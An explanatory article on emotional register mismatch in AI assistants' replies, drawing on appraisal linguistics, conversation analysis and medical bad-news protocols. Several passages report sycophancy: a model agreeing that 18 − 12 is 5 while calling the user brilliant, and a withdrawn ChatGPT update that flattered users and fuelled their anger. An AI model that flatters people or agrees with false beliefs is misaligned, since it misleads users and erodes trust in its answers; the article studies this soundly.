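# Emotional register mismatch in AI assistants' responses

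## What is emotional register mismatch?

Emotional register mismatch is a fault of tone in an AI assistant's reply. It occurs when the feeling expressed in the wording does not suit the situation, as when an assistant congratulates someone on a routine question or comforts a person who is not upset. A reply can have this fault even when its facts are correct.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the March announcement of a new ChatGPT model, compares two replies to a user who asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. The older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." It then discussed the city's surplus of men, its long working hours and its dating apps, and later added that none of this made the user unlovable. OpenAI judged the opening line unnecessary and unhelpful, and conceded that the model's tone could come across as "making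 unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions".

The user had not claimed to be broken. Denying a fear suggests that somebody has it, so telling the user they are not broken implies that they worry they are. People who ask this question may well be lonely, and a little sympathy might be appropriate, but they may also be making a wry complaint about the city. The newer model's reply mentions the user's coming move to New York, which is not in the question, so the assistant may have had more context than the announcement shows. That reply omits the "not broken" line but still assures the user that the trouble is not a personal failure, so the two replies differ more in degree than in kind.

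### Register and warrant

The emotional register of a reply is the kind and strength of feeling its wording expresses. Linguists use "register" for the variety of a language that suits a purpose or occasion, as when a witness says "my father" in court and "dad" at home. Emotional register is the part of register that concerns feeling. Replies can differ in the kind of feeling they express, such as cheer or pity, or in its strength, as "sorry to hear that" and "I'm heartbroken for you" do. The definition concerns only wording, so it leaves open whether a language model feels anything.

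An emotional register mismatch occurs when a reply's emotional register falls outside the range that competent judges who know the facts and the situation would accept. That range is the warranted tone.

Philosophers have developed a similar idea for emotions themselves. Mason explains in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* that an emotion is fitting when its object merits it and its strength is proportionate. Strong admiration for someone who is only slightly admirable is an overreaction, and faint shame at something very shameful is an underreaction. Mason allows that a range of strengths may often be proportionate to the same object, which is one reason to define warranted tone as a range too.

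The analogy needs one amendment, because philosophers separate whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is good to feel it. In an example Mason takes up, a recently widowed parent's full grief would fit the loss, but feeling all of it might be morally bad if that put the children at further risk. Someone judging tone has to weigh both questions together. A person who asks an assistant what time a funeral starts has suffered a loss that merits sorrow, but may still want only the time. The assistant could appropriately give the time with a brief condolence, but three paragraphs of comfort would be too much.

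Psychiatry has long judged whether an emotional expression fits by comparing it with something else. In the mental status examination, a standard part of a clinical interview, clinicians record a patient's affect, the feeling the patient visibly shows. They may compare it with the mood the patient reports, and some also judge whether it suits the situation. StatPearls' *Mental Status Examination*, a reference article for clinicians, describes a patient who reports feeling great while crying, which makes the affect incongruent. Laughter after a car crash may point to physical trauma in an emergency room and to something else in a long-term facility. The tears and the laughter would not be odd on their own, and neither would "Congratulations!" in an AI assistant's response.

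The closest published parallel for AI assistants concerns praise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, compute the excess praise in a reply as

excess = max(0, P − W)

where P is the praise the reply contains and W is the praise the context warrants. W rises with the gap between the quality of what the user contributed and what one would expect from that person. In their examples the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheers a five-year-old for solving a simple sum, which is fine, and then tells an engineer "Great work!" for an equally simple one. Their formula runs in one direction only, since a reply with too little praise scores zero. Register mismatch runs in both.

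Competent judges may disagree about such things. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave the same task to two American schoolteachers with more than 30 years of classroom experience, who had only a definition of praise to work from. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, was 0.58 between the teachers and averaged 0.45 between the teachers and the researchers. So people recognise the fault without special training, but they disagree about where it begins, and norms of praise also vary between cultures. The definition is most reliable for replies well outside the range and can't settle borderline cases.

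### Four forms

The mismatch takes at least four forms.

- Cheer attached to bad or neutral news: "Great question! Your visa expired in March."
- Reassurance without grounds: "Just believe in yourself and it will all work out," to someone who has failed a test three times.
- Sympathy or soothing for someone who showed no distress: "Take a breath, you're not alone in this," ahead of instructions for resetting a router.
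- Flatness where the situation called for feeling: "To close the account, upload the death certificate," to a user who has just mentioned that the customer was her husband.

The failed-test example is reworded from *Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2025), which studied replies to people seeking support on Reddit. The paper defines incongruent positivity as a mismatch between what a person needs emotionally and the positive reply they receive. This is a fault in one reply at one moment, whereas psychologists usually describe toxic positivity as a general insistence on good cheer or a way of coping. *Incongruent Positivity* sorts these replies into three overlapping kinds: dismissive, minimising and unrealistic. A dismissive reply can feel like a rebuke even when it is meant as encouragement. In the paper's example, the assistant advises a student overwhelmed by homework to stop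 overthinking, take a deep breath and move on.

Unprompted soothing is the form of mismatch that users of GPT-5.2 complained about. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that people on Reddit felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information and the assistant assumed they were panicking, and that some cancelled their subscriptions. These complaints show that unprompted soothing happens and annoys some people, but they don't show how many.

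Soothing words can be appropriate when a user has expressed distress. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train assistants, Lambert (2025) imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The warmer of two sample replies acknowledges that this sounds stressful, calls it a normal reaction, and suggests one practice run and some rest. Telling people that their feelings are normal or justified is called validation. The San Francisco reply opens in a similar way, but Lambert's user had said they were panicking, and the San Francisco user had not.

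Flatness is harder to spot, because a flat reply can be full of sympathetic phrases. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) had 29 young Korean adults work through 33 increasingly personal questions with GPT-4o. One participant wrote that staying at home during the COVID pandemic had left them quite depressed, and that the time off afterwards had been difficult too. The model replied that it sounded as if they had been through a lot, said it was glad about their club activities, and proposed the next question. Each phrase is kind enough, but the reply moves on from the depression too quickly. Participants complained that the model attached generic statements of empathy to keywords from their messages, and one noticed that nearly every reply ended by proposing to move on.

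That participant had noticed a template, a fixed sequence of conversational moves that a writer uses in reply to many different messages. A template fits some messages, but a writer who uses it regardless of what a message contains will eventually produce a mismatch.

### Neighbouring faults

A reply can strike the right tone and still be false. In an example from the same OpenAI announcement, when asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason, GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which he signed the previous offseason. The answer was wrong, but the tone was brisk and a little excited, much as a sports fan might want. The reverse happened with the engineer's sum, where the model correctly confirmed the answer and only its praise was out of place.

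Sycophancy is a more closely related problem. It means telling users what they want to hear, above all by agreeing with their mistaken beliefs or approving of their conduct. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and a model that calls the user brilliant and agrees. Without the compliment, the reply would still be sycophantic, but its tone would be unremarkable. A reply can also have a mismatched register without being sycophantic. The users who complained about GPT-5.2, for example, did not want to be told to take a breath.

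Evidence from models' internal activity also suggests that praise and agreement can vary separately. For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between examples with the behaviour and examples without it, then added that difference back while the model produced new replies. Adding the difference for praise increased praise but barely changed how often the model agreed with false claims, and adding the difference for false agreement had little effect on praise. The pattern held in three models. The experiments relied mainly on simple sums and facts and did not cover sympathy or reassurance, so they support a general separation of tone from agreement but do not prove it for every form of mismatch.

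Emotional register mismatch and sycophancy overlap. Flattery is commonly counted as sycophancy, and it is also a mismatch whenever the work does not deserve it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew within days. It describes a model that aimed to please users by flattering them, and also by validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. An assistant that joins in a user's rage may be using its tone to tell them what they want to hear.

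Politeness, which includes thanking people, softening requests and not presuming, also differs from emotional register. "Shall we move on to the next question?" is polite, but it was the wrong reply to a person who had just brought up depression. A friend who responds to news of a redundancy with "That's rotten, what a shabby way to treat you" is being rude about the employer but has probably judged the feeling well.

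### A rejected grant application

Suppose a researcher pastes a letter from a foundation into an assistant and asks, "What does this mean?" The letter is a rejection. The panel rated the project fundable but ranked it 31st, and the foundation had money for 20. Two reviewers doubted that the sample was large enough. The researcher may resubmit by 1 March. Apart from the question, the researcher has written nothing. A templated reply might run:

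> I'm so sorry, this must be incredibly hard to read. First of all, this is not a reflection of your worth as a researcher. The panel rated your project fundable but ranked it 31st, and the foundation had money for 20. Two reviewers doubted that your sample was large enough. The great news is that you can resubmit by 1 March! Every successful scientist has been here, and your breakthrough is closer than you think.

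A fitting one might run:

> The foundation has turned down your application. The panel rated the project fundable but ranked it 31st, and there was money for 20. Two reviewers doubted that your sample was large enough, so that is the first thing to fix if you resubmit. The deadline for resubmitting is 1 March. I'm sorry it isn't better news.

Both replies report the letter accurately, but the templated one adds comments that don't fit the situation. Its opening responds to distress and the next sentence to self-doubt, though the researcher has expressed neither. "Great news" is an odd label for a deadline in a rejection letter, and nothing in the letter supports the forecast of a breakthrough. Without the facts, and with a noun or two changed, the reply could go to anyone rejected by an employer or a journal.

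The fitting reply includes one short expression of regret, so it is not cold. A version that put the regret first, or perhaps left it out, would probably also be acceptable. So would an encouraging remark about the "fundable" rating, since the panel did give that rating. The range of acceptable replies depends on the situation. If the researcher had added that the grant was to pay her salary from May, judges would expect more sympathy and might fault a reply without it. If the person asking were an administrator who files such letters for a whole department, even a brief expression of regret would seem out of place.

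### How developers make an assistant

An AI assistant acquires its manner of speaking in three stages. In pretraining, developers train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base continues a line about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then adds stray facts about governors, treaties and the calendar. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the model learns to answer like an assistant from example replies, which OpenAI describes as ideal responses written by people or by existing models. The third stage is preference training. People compare replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers use those choices to train a reward model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. The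 developers' software then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Companies combine several such signals, and OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply among the things it considers. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and credits it with the warm and engaging answers that people now expect. A reward model of this kind gives the whole reply a single score, which does not distinguish approval of the information from approval of the warmth around it.

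## How can the emotional tone of a reply be described precisely?

The appraisal framework from linguistics can describe tone in more detail than a single score for a whole reply. Martin and White's *The Language of Evaluation* (2005) sets out the framework, which classifies how an English text expresses feelings and evaluations. It has three parts: attitude is the feeling or evaluation itself, engagement is how far the wording leaves room for other views, and graduation is how strongly or sharply the writer puts it.

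### Attitude

In their chapter *Attitude*, Martin and White divide attitude into regions that match the traditional domains of emotion, ethics and aesthetics. Each has subtypes.

- **Affect** is emotion. It covers happiness and unhappiness, security and insecurity (confidence, trust, anxiety), satisfaction and dissatisfaction with how some pursuit is going, and wanting or fearing something that has not happened yet.
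- **Judgement** evaluates people and their behaviour. Judgements of social esteem concern how unusual, capable or resolute someone is, and judgements of social sanction concern how truthful or ethical they are. Martin and White joke that too much negative esteem may call for a therapist, and too much negative sanction for a lawyer.
- **Appreciation** evaluates things: whether they grab or please us, whether they hang together, and whether they are worth anything.

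Sentence frames are a rough test for distinguishing affect, judgement and appreciation. An affect word fits "I feel ___ about it", a judgement word fits "It was ___ of them to do that", and an appreciation word fits "I consider it ___". The category depends on the target as much as the word, so "a skilful player" is judgement and "a skilful innings" is appreciation. An assistant's "Great question!" is appreciation of the question, though it also compliments the person who asked.

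When describing affect, it also matters whose feeling it is. "I'm sorry" expresses the assistant's own feeling, while "you must be devastated" attributes one to the user. OpenAI was referring to feelings attributed to the user when it admitted that its model made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions.

### Engagement and graduation

"The banks have been greedy" is a bare assertion, which mentions no other view. "In my view the banks have been greedy" allows that others may disagree, and Martin and White call this kind of wording expansive. They call "There can be no denying the banks have been greedy" contractive, because it acknowledges disagreement but rules it out. Reporting verbs differ in the same way. A writer who says that a historian "demonstrates" something endorses it, while "claims" leaves open whether it is true. A writer who refers to "the government's betrayal" takes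 it for granted that there was a betrayal.

Negation is also a contractive device when it brings up another view in order to reject it, as "you're not broken" does. But *A stepwise method for annotating APPRAISAL* (Fuoli, 2018) points out that some negatives merely report a fact, as in a sentence saying that certain restaurants in segregated wartime Washington did not admit Black customers. "Your visa is not valid" is probably also a factual negative, since it doesn't respond to anyone's opinion.

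Graduation has two scales, force and focus. Force is intensity, which runs from "a little upset" to "incredibly upset". Focus sharpens the edges of a category, as in "a true setback", or blurs them, as in "a setback of sorts". English seems to have more ways to strengthen the expression of feeling than to weaken it, according to Martin and White.

### Stated and implied feeling

A text can convey feeling without naming it. Martin and White take their example from a song by Archie Roach, an Indigenous Australian singer whom white authorities took from his family as a child. Roach describes his father as "fighting mad", which states the anger and is called inscribed attitude. The father's words, "you touch my kids and you fight me", are called invoked attitude because almost anyone can hear the anger in them, though they contain no emotion word.

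Invoked attitude depends on the reader. People of different backgrounds may take the same facts differently, so Martin and White advise analysts to say whose reading they are giving. Invoked attitude also depends on the surrounding text, because a stated feeling tends to affect how readers take the plain sentences near it. In a passage Martin and White discuss, an art critic praises a school's painted doors, and the word "achievement" sounds neutral the first time and admiring the second. A sympathetic opening can have the same effect in a reply, so that after "this must be incredibly hard to read", even the ranking of 31st sounds like bad news.

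### The two replies, phrase by phrase

The table applies these labels to two replies to the researcher whose grant application failed, one templated and one fitting. Phrases marked "both" appear in both replies, with trivial differences in wording.

| Reply | Phrase | Attitude | Engagement and graduation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templated | "I'm so sorry" | Assistant's unhappiness, stated | "So" raises the force |
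| Templated | "this must be incredibly hard to read" | Negative reaction to the letter, stated; researcher's distress, implied | "Must" marks an inference; "incredibly" raises the force |
| Templated | "this is not a reflection of your worth as a researcher" | Judgement of the researcher's capacity | Denial, which brings up low worth in order to reject it |
| Both | "fundable but ranked it 31st" | Appreciation of the project's value, mixed | Panel's view, reported; "but" counters the good rating |
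| Both | "money for 20" | None stated | Bare assertion |
| Both | "doubted that your sample was large enough" | Negative appreciation of the sample | Reviewers' view, reported |
| Templated | "The great news is that you can resubmit by 1 March!" | Positive appreciation of the news | Takes for granted that the news is great; "great" and the exclamation mark raise the force |
| Templated | "Every successful scientist has been here" | Judgement of scientists' capacity, stated; the researcher's normality, implied | Bare assertion; "every" allows no exceptions |
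| Templated | "your breakthrough is closer than you think" | Positive appreciation of future work, stated; security, implied | Takes the breakthrough for granted; "than you think" counters a supposed pessimism |
| Fitting | "The foundation has turned down your application" | None stated; disappointment, perhaps implied | Bare assertion |
| Fitting | "the first thing to fix if you resubmit" | Negative appreciation of the sample, implied by "fix" | "If" leaves the decision to the researcher |
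| Fitting | "The deadline for resubmitting is 1 March" | None | Bare assertion |
| Fitting | "I'm sorry it isn't better news" | Assistant's unhappiness, stated; mild negative appreciation of the news | Nothing strengthens "sorry" |

Another analyst might change some of these labels, for instance by counting "hard to read" as affect. They would probably still find that only the templated reply attributes feelings to the researcher. Both replies contain "sorry", which in the fitting reply expresses regret of ordinary strength about the news.

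Suppose the templated reply had ended, "You will absolutely get the next one." The sentence invites confidence, which is a form of security in the framework. It also predicts a panel's decision. "Will" makes the prediction flat, and "absolutely" intensifies it and rules out a second rejection. Fuoli finds that the word "confident" can likewise express a feeling of security and rule out doubt at the same time. The sentence is kind, but nothing in the letter supports its prediction. "You have a reasonable chance next time" is a weaker claim, and the "fundable" rating is at least some evidence for it. "I hope you get the next one" only expresses a wish, which a reader can accept without believing anything about the next panel.

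The framework also suggests why a sympathetic opening can feel too familiar. Martin and White connect evaluation with social distance. The better people know each other, the more kinds of feeling they share and the less they need to spell out. They recall a waiter at a Seattle seafood restaurant who sat down with them and described his reactions to the menu, though no one had asked his opinion of a particular dish. He was trying to be friendly, but his British and Australian customers found it intrusive. An assistant that tells a stranger how hard a letter must be to read assumes a similar closeness, and some users will mind it more than others.

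### Alignment and affiliation

The labels so far describe a reply on its own, while conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, describes how a response relates to what the other person has just said. *Stance, Alignment, and Affiliation During Storytelling* (Stivers, 2008) examined about 40 stories told in videotaped, everyday conversation in American English. It distinguishes two things a listener can do. Alignment is cooperating with the activity under way, such as by letting the teller finish. Affiliation is endorsing the teller's stance, the feeling the teller conveys about the events.

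"Mm hm" in the middle of a story only aligns. Stivers argues that a nod at the same point also affiliates, because the listener claims to see what the events were like for the teller. At the end of a story, a nod alone is not enough. In one recording, Lianne reports that a friend and the friend's boyfriend had a "great last night together" before separating. Taryn nods and immediately adds, "That's awesome." In another, two men recall skateboarding down steep hills in ridiculous helmets. Their listener only nods, and one of the men concludes that the listener "could give a damn". A listener can also respond too strongly too early. Nancy exclaims that a play sounds "so good" while Hyla is still describing the plot, and Hyla tells her to wait.

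The right response depends on the teller's stance as well as on the event. In one recording, a man tells his housemate that a neighbour yelled at him because their dog had escaped. Stivers notes that "Oh that's horrible!" would have been an affiliative answer if the man had presented this as a serious problem, but not if he had taken a quite different stance towards it.

Stivers studied people talking face to face, so applying the findings to written exchanges with an assistant is an inference. But a user's message normally arrives complete, which puts the assistant in roughly the position of a listener at the end of a story. If the user has told a story and conveyed a feeling about it, a reply that only acknowledges the message will probably fall short. GPT-4o's reply to the participant who mentioned being depressed during the pandemic had this fault. It aligned in a sense, by continuing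 the sequence of questions, but it barely took up the participant's stance. The researcher with the rejection letter told no story and conveyed no stance, so a cooperative reply only had to explain the letter. The templated reply instead attributed a stance to the researcher and then affiliated with it.

### Emotion appraisal theory

Psychologists use "appraisal" differently from Martin and White, to mean a person's evaluation of an event. Emotion appraisal theory holds that emotions arise from these evaluations, a view that Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, take from the psychologist Klaus Scherer. In Martin and White's framework, "I'm furious" is text that expresses affect, whereas in the psychological theory the fury results from an appraisal, perhaps the belief that somebody has treated the speaker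 unfairly.

In Richard Lazarus's version of the theory, a person first judges whether an event matters to their goals and whether it helps or hinders them. They also judge who is responsible, whether they can change the situation or at least adjust to it, and whether they expect it to improve. Scherer arranges similar judgments as a sequence of checks, first of the event's relevance, then its implications, then the person's ability to cope, and finally its fit with their standards. Particular combinations of judgments go with particular emotions. Anger is likely when an event matters, hinders a goal and is somebody else's fault. Anxiety also involves a threat to something that matters, but nobody is obviously to blame.

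Several feelings could therefore make sense in response to the rejection letter. The researcher might have been anxious while the panel was deliberating, but once the refusal was certain, disappointment would be more likely. If the foundation ran out of money, nobody is much to blame. Anger would make sense if the reviewers misread the sample size, and regret would make sense if the researcher knew the sample was small and applied anyway. Control also matters, because a researcher who can recruit more participants before 1 March has a reason for hope that one whose study has closed lacks. An administrator who files such letters has no goal at stake and may feel nothing. The templated reply suits only someone who takes the refusal as a judgment of their ability and sees little prospect of improvement.

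Critics have objected that the theory makes emotion too deliberate, since people often react before they have had time to reason. Later versions address this by adding fast evaluations that draw on memory. When used to describe tone, the theory can show which feelings would make sense given certain beliefs, but the assistant may not know the user's beliefs. Knowing that a feeling makes sense also doesn't determine whether a reply should address it.

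### How well the labels hold up

A simple sentiment score captures valence, meaning how negative or positive a text is, but loses most other information about its tone. The templated reply opens with heavy sympathy and closes with heavy cheer, so its average score could fall near the middle, close to the fitting reply's. Read and Carroll (2012), in *Annotating expressions of Appraisal in English*, list what an automatic appraisal analysis could add: the type of evaluation, its strength, and whether an opinion is the author's own or somebody else's. Whose opinion it is matters in the grant replies because the doubts about the sample are the reviewers', so an assistant that reports them is not being cold.

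Those gains depend on people applying the labels consistently, which is difficult. In a study by Read and Carroll, two annotators labelled book reviews. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as F-scores, which measure overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The annotators scored 0.70 for finding evaluative expressions, 0.59 for judgement, 0.57 for appreciation and 0.52 for affect, the category closest to emotional register.

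Imamovic and colleagues' own annotators agreed less. The researchers taught 24 linguistics students the attitude categories over a semester and had two students label each of 22 TED talks, sentence by sentence. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Agreement averaged 0.38 on whether a sentence evaluated anything, 0.23 on affect, 0.20 on appreciation and 0.19 on judgement.

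The study's design explains some of this. All the students were working in a second language, and the guidelines did not tell them whether to label stated or implied attitude. Whole sentences were also a poor unit to label. When one speaker said that biologists get "furious" at talk of alien life because there is "absolutely" no evidence for it yet, one student labelled the fury and the other labelled the rest of the sentence.

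Annotators can disagree about where shorter units begin and end. Fuoli shows that a single sentence from a company report could contain one to five evaluative expressions, depending on where the annotator draws the boundaries. Some words also fit several labels. A company with "diligent" financial management might be persevering, conscientious or simply competent. Fuoli recommends writing a manual for the material at hand that records how to settle such cases, then checking whether independent annotators agree.

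The basic division into affect, judgement and appreciation has some support. *Language patterns and ATTITUDE revisited* reports that adjectives in the three categories occur in different grammatical patterns. This suggests that the categories reflect real distinctions and that much of the difficulty lies in applying them to particular sentences. The subtypes have weaker support, and Martin and White offer their maps of feeling as hypotheses.

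Language models have similar trouble. An early test, *Using ChatGPT for Annotation of Attitude within the Appraisal Theory* (Imamovic, Deilen and colleagues, 2024), found that ChatGPT was usually right when it marked an expression as evaluative, but missed many others and failed on the finer categories. In the 2026 study, Imamovic and colleagues compared three open models with an experienced linguist. Alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.47 on affect, 0.30 to 0.33 on appreciation, and 0.23 to 0.33 on judgement. The students had agreed with the same linguist less than the models did on all three. These were mid-sized models, well behind the best of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

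The models also often mislabelled judgement as affect. They correctly identified 84 to 90% of the sentences that expressed affect but only 16 to 22% of those that expressed judgement. A researcher who used such a model to study assistants might therefore count "you're clearly very capable" as an expression of emotion. Further training on the linguist's labels did not fix this. It made one model better at spotting evaluative sentences but lowered its F-score on affect from 0.74 to 0.17.

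Appraisals in the psychological sense seem easier for a model to rate. Ruder and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 21 of them from written descriptions of events, and it did about as well as human readers or slightly better. But both human readers and models have to infer someone else's view from a text, and Ruder and colleagues point out that the most accurate ratings come from the people who had the experience. The researcher with the rejection letter wrote only "What does this mean?", which gives any reader very little evidence of the researcher's view.

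## How do skilled people deliver bad news?

Doctors face a similar problem when they have to tell a patient that a cancer has spread. They know the facts, but not what the patient already suspects or how much the patient wants to hear. *SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000) sets out a six-step protocol for these conversations, in which the doctor asks about both before giving any results. *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES* (McCollom and Tsang, 2026) reports that the 2000 paper is still the most frequently accessed article in *The Oncologist*, which published it.

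Baile and colleagues count news as bad if it seriously worsens a person's view of their future. How bad it is therefore depends on what the person expected. A woman who thinks she has strained her back will probably be shocked to learn that her breast cancer has returned, while someone who has feared a recurrence for weeks may be less surprised.

### The six steps of SPIKES

The name is an acronym of the steps.

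1. Setting. The doctor rehearses the conversation, finds a private room, silences the pager and sits down. Sitting shows that the doctor is not in a hurry, so the tone is calm and attentive before anyone mentions a result.
2. Perception. The doctor asks an open question, such as "What have you been told about your medical situation so far?" The tone is neutral, and the answer shows how far the news will fall short of the patient's expectations.
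3. Invitation. The doctor asks how much detail the patient would like. Most patients want all of it, but some don't, and Baile and colleagues regard avoiding information as a valid way of coping.
4. Knowledge. The doctor gives a short warning, such as "I'm sorry to tell you that…", and then the facts, a little at a time and in ordinary words ("spread", not "metastasized"). The tone is plain without being brutal. The doctor may express regret but does not yet comment on the patient's feelings.
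5. Emotions. The doctor watches for a reaction, works out what the patient is feeling and why, and then says something that connects the feeling with its cause. Most of the warmth in the protocol belongs here.
6. Strategy and summary. If the patient is ready, they discuss what to do next. Hope enters at this point, and the doctor ties it to things that medicine can still achieve, such as controlling pain.

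Sympathy therefore comes mainly after the news and in response to something the patient has shown. In an example from the protocol, a doctor tells a patient that the chemotherapy doesn't seem to be working and that the tumour has grown somewhat. The patient, who had been afraid of this, cries. The doctor moves his chair closer, offers a tissue and pauses before he says, "I wish the news were better." When a patient stays silent, Baile and colleagues recommend asking a question before offering empathy, because silence can mean many things. Validation, such as "I guess anyone might have that same reaction", comes later, once the feeling is in the open.

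The templated reply to the researcher with the rejected grant application reverses this order by putting the sympathy first.

Buckman told a cancer conference that the SPIKES protocol was meant to put some space between the messenger and the message, so that a doctor could be supportive even though the message was bad (CancerNetwork, *SPIKES Six-Point Protocol Helps Physicians Break Bad News*). On this view, the doctor should treat the patient warmly but can describe the tumour plainly.

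Doctors find giving bad news hard. Baile and colleagues surveyed people at a conference session on communication, most of whom gave bad news at least five times a month. About 58% said the hardest part was being honest without taking away hope, and 52% expected the emotions step to be the hardest part of the protocol.

The steps can also become a template themselves. Baile and colleagues say some conversations don't need all six steps and contrast their flexible approach with a "rigid recipe". In *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists*, cancer patients liked the advice to wait for a reaction, and one imagined being able to take a deep breath or even cry. But others worried that a doctor who followed a strict protocol would seem more distant.

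### Forecasting, bluntness and stalling

The warning in the fourth step draws on the sociologist Douglas Maynard's work on how people tell and receive news. *On “realization” in everyday life* (Maynard, 1996) compares three strategies. A blunt speaker announces the news without preparation. A stalling speaker puts it off, perhaps by using euphemism or false reassurance when the listener looks upset. A forecasting speaker warns that bad news is coming and then gives it.

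Forecasting works best because very bad news can disorient people, and a warning gives them a moment to adjust and begin to work out what has changed. Bluntness tends to leave them feeling alone and angry with the messenger. Stalling lets them wrongly assume the news is good. Aaron (2024), in *Client Science*, applies these findings to lawyers and warns that clients may stay angry for a long time if they feel that a lawyer was abrupt, stalled or didn't care.

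Skilled people keep the forecast of bad news short and give the news immediately after it. "I'm sorry to tell you that the foundation has turned down your application" does both in one sentence. The templated reply also opens with "I'm so sorry", but it follows with a remark about the researcher's worth and never states that the foundation said no. The researcher has to infer the rejection from being ranked 31st when there was money for 20.

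People often convey bad news indirectly. *On an actual virtual servo mechanism for guessing bad news* analyses a fragment of conversation in which the speaker leads the listener to guess the bad news, so that the speaker doesn't have to say it. This can be considerate between friends, but it is less helpful to someone who has asked what a letter means.

*Bad News, Good News* (Maynard, 2003) describes how people hesitate over bad news and approach it gradually, but tell good news promptly and with open pleasure. The person most affected by bad news often responds stoically, so someone who shows no distress may still feel it. The researcher who asks only "What does this mean?" might be reacting stoically or simply asking a question. In either case, a brief expression of regret fits better than a paragraph of comfort.

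### The bright side

Cheerful remarks can be appropriate in conversations about bad news, but usually late in them. *The structure of death announcements* (Holt, 1993) examined telephone calls in which one person told another that somebody had died. The calls were surprisingly uniform. The speakers often treated the death as bad news at first, and their comments frequently became more positive afterward. Many calls ended with what Holt calls a bright side sequence, in which the speakers took an openly positive view of the news. They might, for instance, agree that a very old man had not suffered.

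The bright side sequence also seems to help speakers close the topic. This may explain why someone who looks on the bright side before the other person has said anything can sound dismissive, as if they were trying to end the conversation. GPT-4o's reply to the participant who had been depressed during the pandemic had this problem. The templated grant reply goes from condolence to "great news" in five sentences, without any input from the researcher. Holt's speakers reached the bright side over several turns, and each could hear whether the other was ready.

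Holt described what people do but did not show that it comforts listeners. The pattern is still evidence of what listeners are used to, so a reply that departs from it is likely to sound odd.

### How ordinary people go wrong

Many people avoid giving bad news at all. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment in which Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested the effect. While each participant worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that someone who wasn't there should call home. Some participants heard that the call was about good news, and others that it was about bad news. The experimenters then left, and the missing person, who was secretly working with them, walked in.

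Thirty-five of the 36 participants mentioned that there was a message. The participants knew almost nothing about the news except whether it was good or bad. When it was good, 82% said so, but only 26% did when it was bad, even though the accomplice asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

In a follow-up two years later, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague found that the reluctance depended on who was listening. When participants spoke to an uninvolved third party, 85% passed on whether the news was good or bad. When they spoke to the person concerned, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news.

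People may often hesitate to share bad news out of kindness. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time, and that the friend then asked about it in person, by text or by email. On a seven-point scale, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.4 if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did, and fear of making a bad impression did not reliably predict it. Earlier studies put more weight on self-protection, and Dibble suggests that close friends may have less need to manage impressions. The students were also only imagining the situation.

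It can be rational for people to protect themselves when they deliver bad news. According to the British Psychological Society, 11 experiments by Leslie John and colleagues at Harvard found that people think less of those who bring them bad news, even when the messenger clearly had no control over it.

People delivering mixed news can also spare themselves by starting with the good part. The psychologists Angela Legg and Kate Sweeny ran three experiments on whether good or bad news should come first. In one, participants who had filled in a personality inventory were due to give or receive feedback on it. Florida Tech's *Good or bad news first?* reports that the researchers assigned these roles at random. More than 75% of recipients wanted the bad news first, but the givers preferred to begin with the good news.

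Legg and Sweeny also studied the "bad news sandwich", which puts the bad news between two pieces of good news, and concluded that it mainly benefits the person giving the news, according to TheBlaze's *Do you want the good news or bad news first?* (2013). The best order also depends on what the news is for, according to Newman's *Good News or Bad News* (2013). Hearing the bad news first leaves people less worried but also less motivated to change their behaviour. A patient who can do nothing about a diagnosis may be better off hearing the worst first, while someone who needs to act on criticism may do more about it if the criticism comes last.

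Both considerations apply to the rejected grant application. The researcher cannot change the decision but needs to address the sample size before March, so the fitting reply opens with the refusal and then names the sample size as the first thing to fix. The templated reply resembles a sandwich, but it surrounds the bad news with comfort and optimism instead of good news from the letter.

Doctors, who have far more practice, sometimes soften the facts themselves. For *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* (2001), Lamont and Christakis telephoned doctors who had just referred cancer patients to five hospices in Chicago and asked how long each patient was likely to live. Twenty questions later, they asked what the doctor would tell the patient if the patient or family insisted on an estimate.

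The doctors estimated how long 300 patients would live. They would have told 37% of the patients that same estimate, given 40% a different one, and given 23% no figure at all. Of the altered figures, 70% were more optimistic than the doctor's actual estimate, usually by about a month. Doctors expected the patients they would have given these optimistic figures to die sooner, after 81 days on average, compared with 117 days for the patients they would have told frankly.

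Deliberate softening accounted for only part of the error. The typical patient lived 26 days, but the doctors' typical private estimate was 75 days, and the typical figure they said they would give patients was 90. Even a candid doctor would have been much too hopeful. Lamont and Christakis asked the doctors what they would say, but did not observe what they told patients.

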